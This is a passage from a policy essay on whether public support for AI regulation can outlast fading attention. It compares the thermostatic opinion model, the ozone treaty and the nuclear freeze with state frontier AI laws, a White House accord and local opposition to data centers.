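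Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about federal spending from 1977 to 1991. For each 1% rise in the defense budget, net support for more defense spending (the share who said "too little" minus the share who said "too much") fell by 2.7 points. A 1% rise in total funding for social programs lowered net support for spending on them by only 0.18 points. People showed no clear reaction to the separate budgets for health, education or the environment, probably because they heard little about them.

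So the thermostatic model works only when people notice the policy. If demand for AI rules fell next month, SB 53 would be a poor explanation, because few Americans could describe it. A federal law that Congress had fought over for months would be a much better one. The model may also fit some issues better than others. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, applies it to issues that divide the parties and uses different models for the rest, and AI only partly divides the parties.

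A weak law can therefore use up the demand for a strong one, which is a problem for advocates. A promise might do the same even if no policy changes, because people respond to the policy they think they have. But AI systems keep getting more capable. If the public wants stricter rules as capabilities grow, *P*∗ will keep rising and demand may stay high despite new laws.

### The ozone treaty

The treaty that protects the ozone layer has kept support in both American parties for nearly 40 years, though it has received hardly any public attention for most of that time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and the subject faded from the news.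 Then in 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Satellite images showed the loss as a hole in the sky, and the public understood the risk of skin cancer.

Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut their use of CFCs by half. President Ronald Reagan, a Republican who generally disliked regulation, overruled skeptics in his administration to support it, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, so the image of it probably helped the treaty.

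DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had spent years calling the danger unproven, but it accepted international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making the gases. The science had become stronger, but a worldwide limit would also benefit DuPont commercially. It would create a market for more expensive substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to make, and would keep the company from facing strict American rules that its foreign competitors escaped.

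The Montreal Protocol became stricter after public attention faded. Its members can speed up cuts to chemicals it already covers without seeking approval from every national legislature again, and expert panels report to them on a fixed schedule. It also restricts trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. In 1995 some House Republicans tried to undo the American ban and failed. By then manufacturers had paid to switch away from CFCs, and lifting the ban would have rewarded those that hadn't. In 2022, when the parties were more than 50 points apart on climate policy, 21 Republican senators still voted for an amendment to the treaty that limits a group of greenhouse gases used in air conditioners.

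AI has a few of these advantages. The most capable systems come from a small number of companies, as CFCs did, and some of those AI companies accept rules. But AI has no equivalent of the substitutes for CFCs. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, whereas nobody can offer a system that is clearly safe and as useful as the best AI. For example, the ability to find flaws in software helps both security teams and criminals. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's sales, while AI is nearly all of OpenAI's business. The treaty is therefore a more encouraging precedent for audits, which cost AI companies relatively little, than for a slowdown.

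### The nuclear freeze

A slowdown has more in common with the nuclear freeze. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot or a placard. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York against the arms race, and that year voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it. In 1984 Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. The movement shrank quickly after that, and in 1987 its main organization merged with an older peace group.

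Polls regularly found that more than two-thirds of Americans still favored a freeze, but most of them chose a president for other reasons. Reagan had also opened arms talks with the Soviet Union in 1982 and proposed a missile shield in 1983. In Wlezien's terms, people may have thought that *P* was rising, although the arsenals were still growing. The resolution would not have been binding, so even a victory in the Senate would have created no agency or deadline to keep attention on the subject.

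The campaign did leave an organization, now called Peace Action, and thousands of people who had learned to run a local campaign. Some historians also credit the campaign with pushing Reagan toward arms control. In 1987 he signed a treaty that went further than a freeze by eliminating a class of missiles. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019. However, Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in Moscow explains the treaty at least as well.

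*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new public movement, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow down AI. Like the freeze, the demand is simple and depends on a rival power doing the same, and it seems to poll about as well as the freeze did. Supporters of a slowdown have not shown that they can draw large street protests, as the freeze did. But people who want AI rules already have some laws, which the freeze campaign never won.

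### State AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws on frontier AI. They put most of their requirements on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. The laws use that term more broadly than most researchers do, for an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The details below come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and, for California, from Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*:

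| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (safety plans and audits from 2028) |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year |
| Highest fine for a violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

These laws would probably survive a loss of public interest. Repealing one would take a legislative majority, and the Illinois bill passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk. New York charges large developers fees to pay for its program, so its regulator depends less on legislators remembering to fund it. The regulator can also consider new reporting requirements without a new law. The companies must publish their reports even when no journalist asks for them, and each report gives journalists and legislators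 a new reason to look at the subject.

The laws have so few opponents partly because they require little. The New York legislature's original bill would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. An audit requirement was also dropped after negotiations in which industry had a strong influence (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, 2026).

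The Illinois law kept its audits despite objections from the industry association TechNet, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law. But the auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety plan. Scott Wisor, an advocate who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could follow its plan and still release something risky (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

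A law can also stay in force and do very little. Someone in state government has to read the incident reports, and an attorney general has to take companies to court. Both jobs are easier to neglect when voters aren't watching. Money can also run short. In Downs's essay, the Office of Economic Opportunity outlived the surge of interest in poverty but had far less money than it needed.

Congress is the bigger threat to the three state laws because it could override them all at once. A bipartisan draft in June would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but none of the three bills from December would override stronger state laws. All three states also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own, though Illinois allows this only if the federal rule requires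 audits at least as rigorous as its own.

### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026 covers some of the same issues but has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

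In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The White House says they will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by the January date (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

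The deadlines make the accord easier to check than a general promise of safety, because journalists can ask each company on January 1 for the name of its auditor. But a company could hire an auditor, give it little access and still meet the deadline. The new commitments are too vague, a fault that *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) also found in similar promises from 2023 and recommended fixing.

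If public interest fell in the spring, the accord would depend almost entirely on the companies' goodwill and on whether this president, or the next one, still cared. Parts of it could last anyway, since an auditor that a company hires in 2026 could later do the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. The signers also accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Until that happens, the accord's main effect on public opinion may be to make people think the government has dealt with the problem.

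Organized groups fall somewhere between the laws and the accord in how well they survive a loss of public attention. They need donors, who can lose interest, but a group with a few paid staff can still go to a committee hearing that no reporter attends. The rival political committees that spend money on AI, including some that oppose strict rules, have the same advantage.

### Data centers

Opposition to data centers may fade more slowly than general worry about AI, because it concerns a particular building in a particular place. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, including 31% who were strongly opposed, while 21% supported them. In September, 72% told Quinnipiac University that they opposed an AI data center in their community, according to EconoTimes. Much of the increase probably comes from differences in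 the questions, since 30% were neutral in the first poll and only 7% took no side in the second. Among people who took a side, opposition rose from 70% to 77%.

Residents can object at a planning hearing, and there are few enough of them that each can make a difference. Reducing catastrophic risk, by contrast, would benefit everyone, so each person can leave the work to someone else, and there is seldom an upcoming meeting at which to object.

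Local campaigns have sometimes led to national policy. In 1978, residents of Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, learned that a chemical waste dump was making their homes unsafe. Their campaign to be relocated helped persuade Congress to pass a national law on toxic waste sites two years later, and their leader, Lois Gibbs, founded an organization that helped other towns. People who campaign against data centers could likewise learn to lobby, and politicians could learn that they can lose votes over AI.

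The law that followed Love Canal dealt with the hazard the residents had complained about, but a company can answer most complaints about data centers by paying for its own electricity or building elsewhere, without making its AI any safer. Some of the groups that complained would then disband. Legislators might also feel that a bill on electricity prices had dealt with AI for the year.

Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger. Annenberg found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but based on its published totals, the share of the public who both held that view and opposed a local data center could be anywhere from 14% to 49%. Annenberg asked the same people both questions, so its full data could narrow that range. To find out whether one view leads to the other, researchers would have to ask residents about both AI safety tests and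 data centers, once before a company proposes a data center nearby and again a year after the dispute ends.
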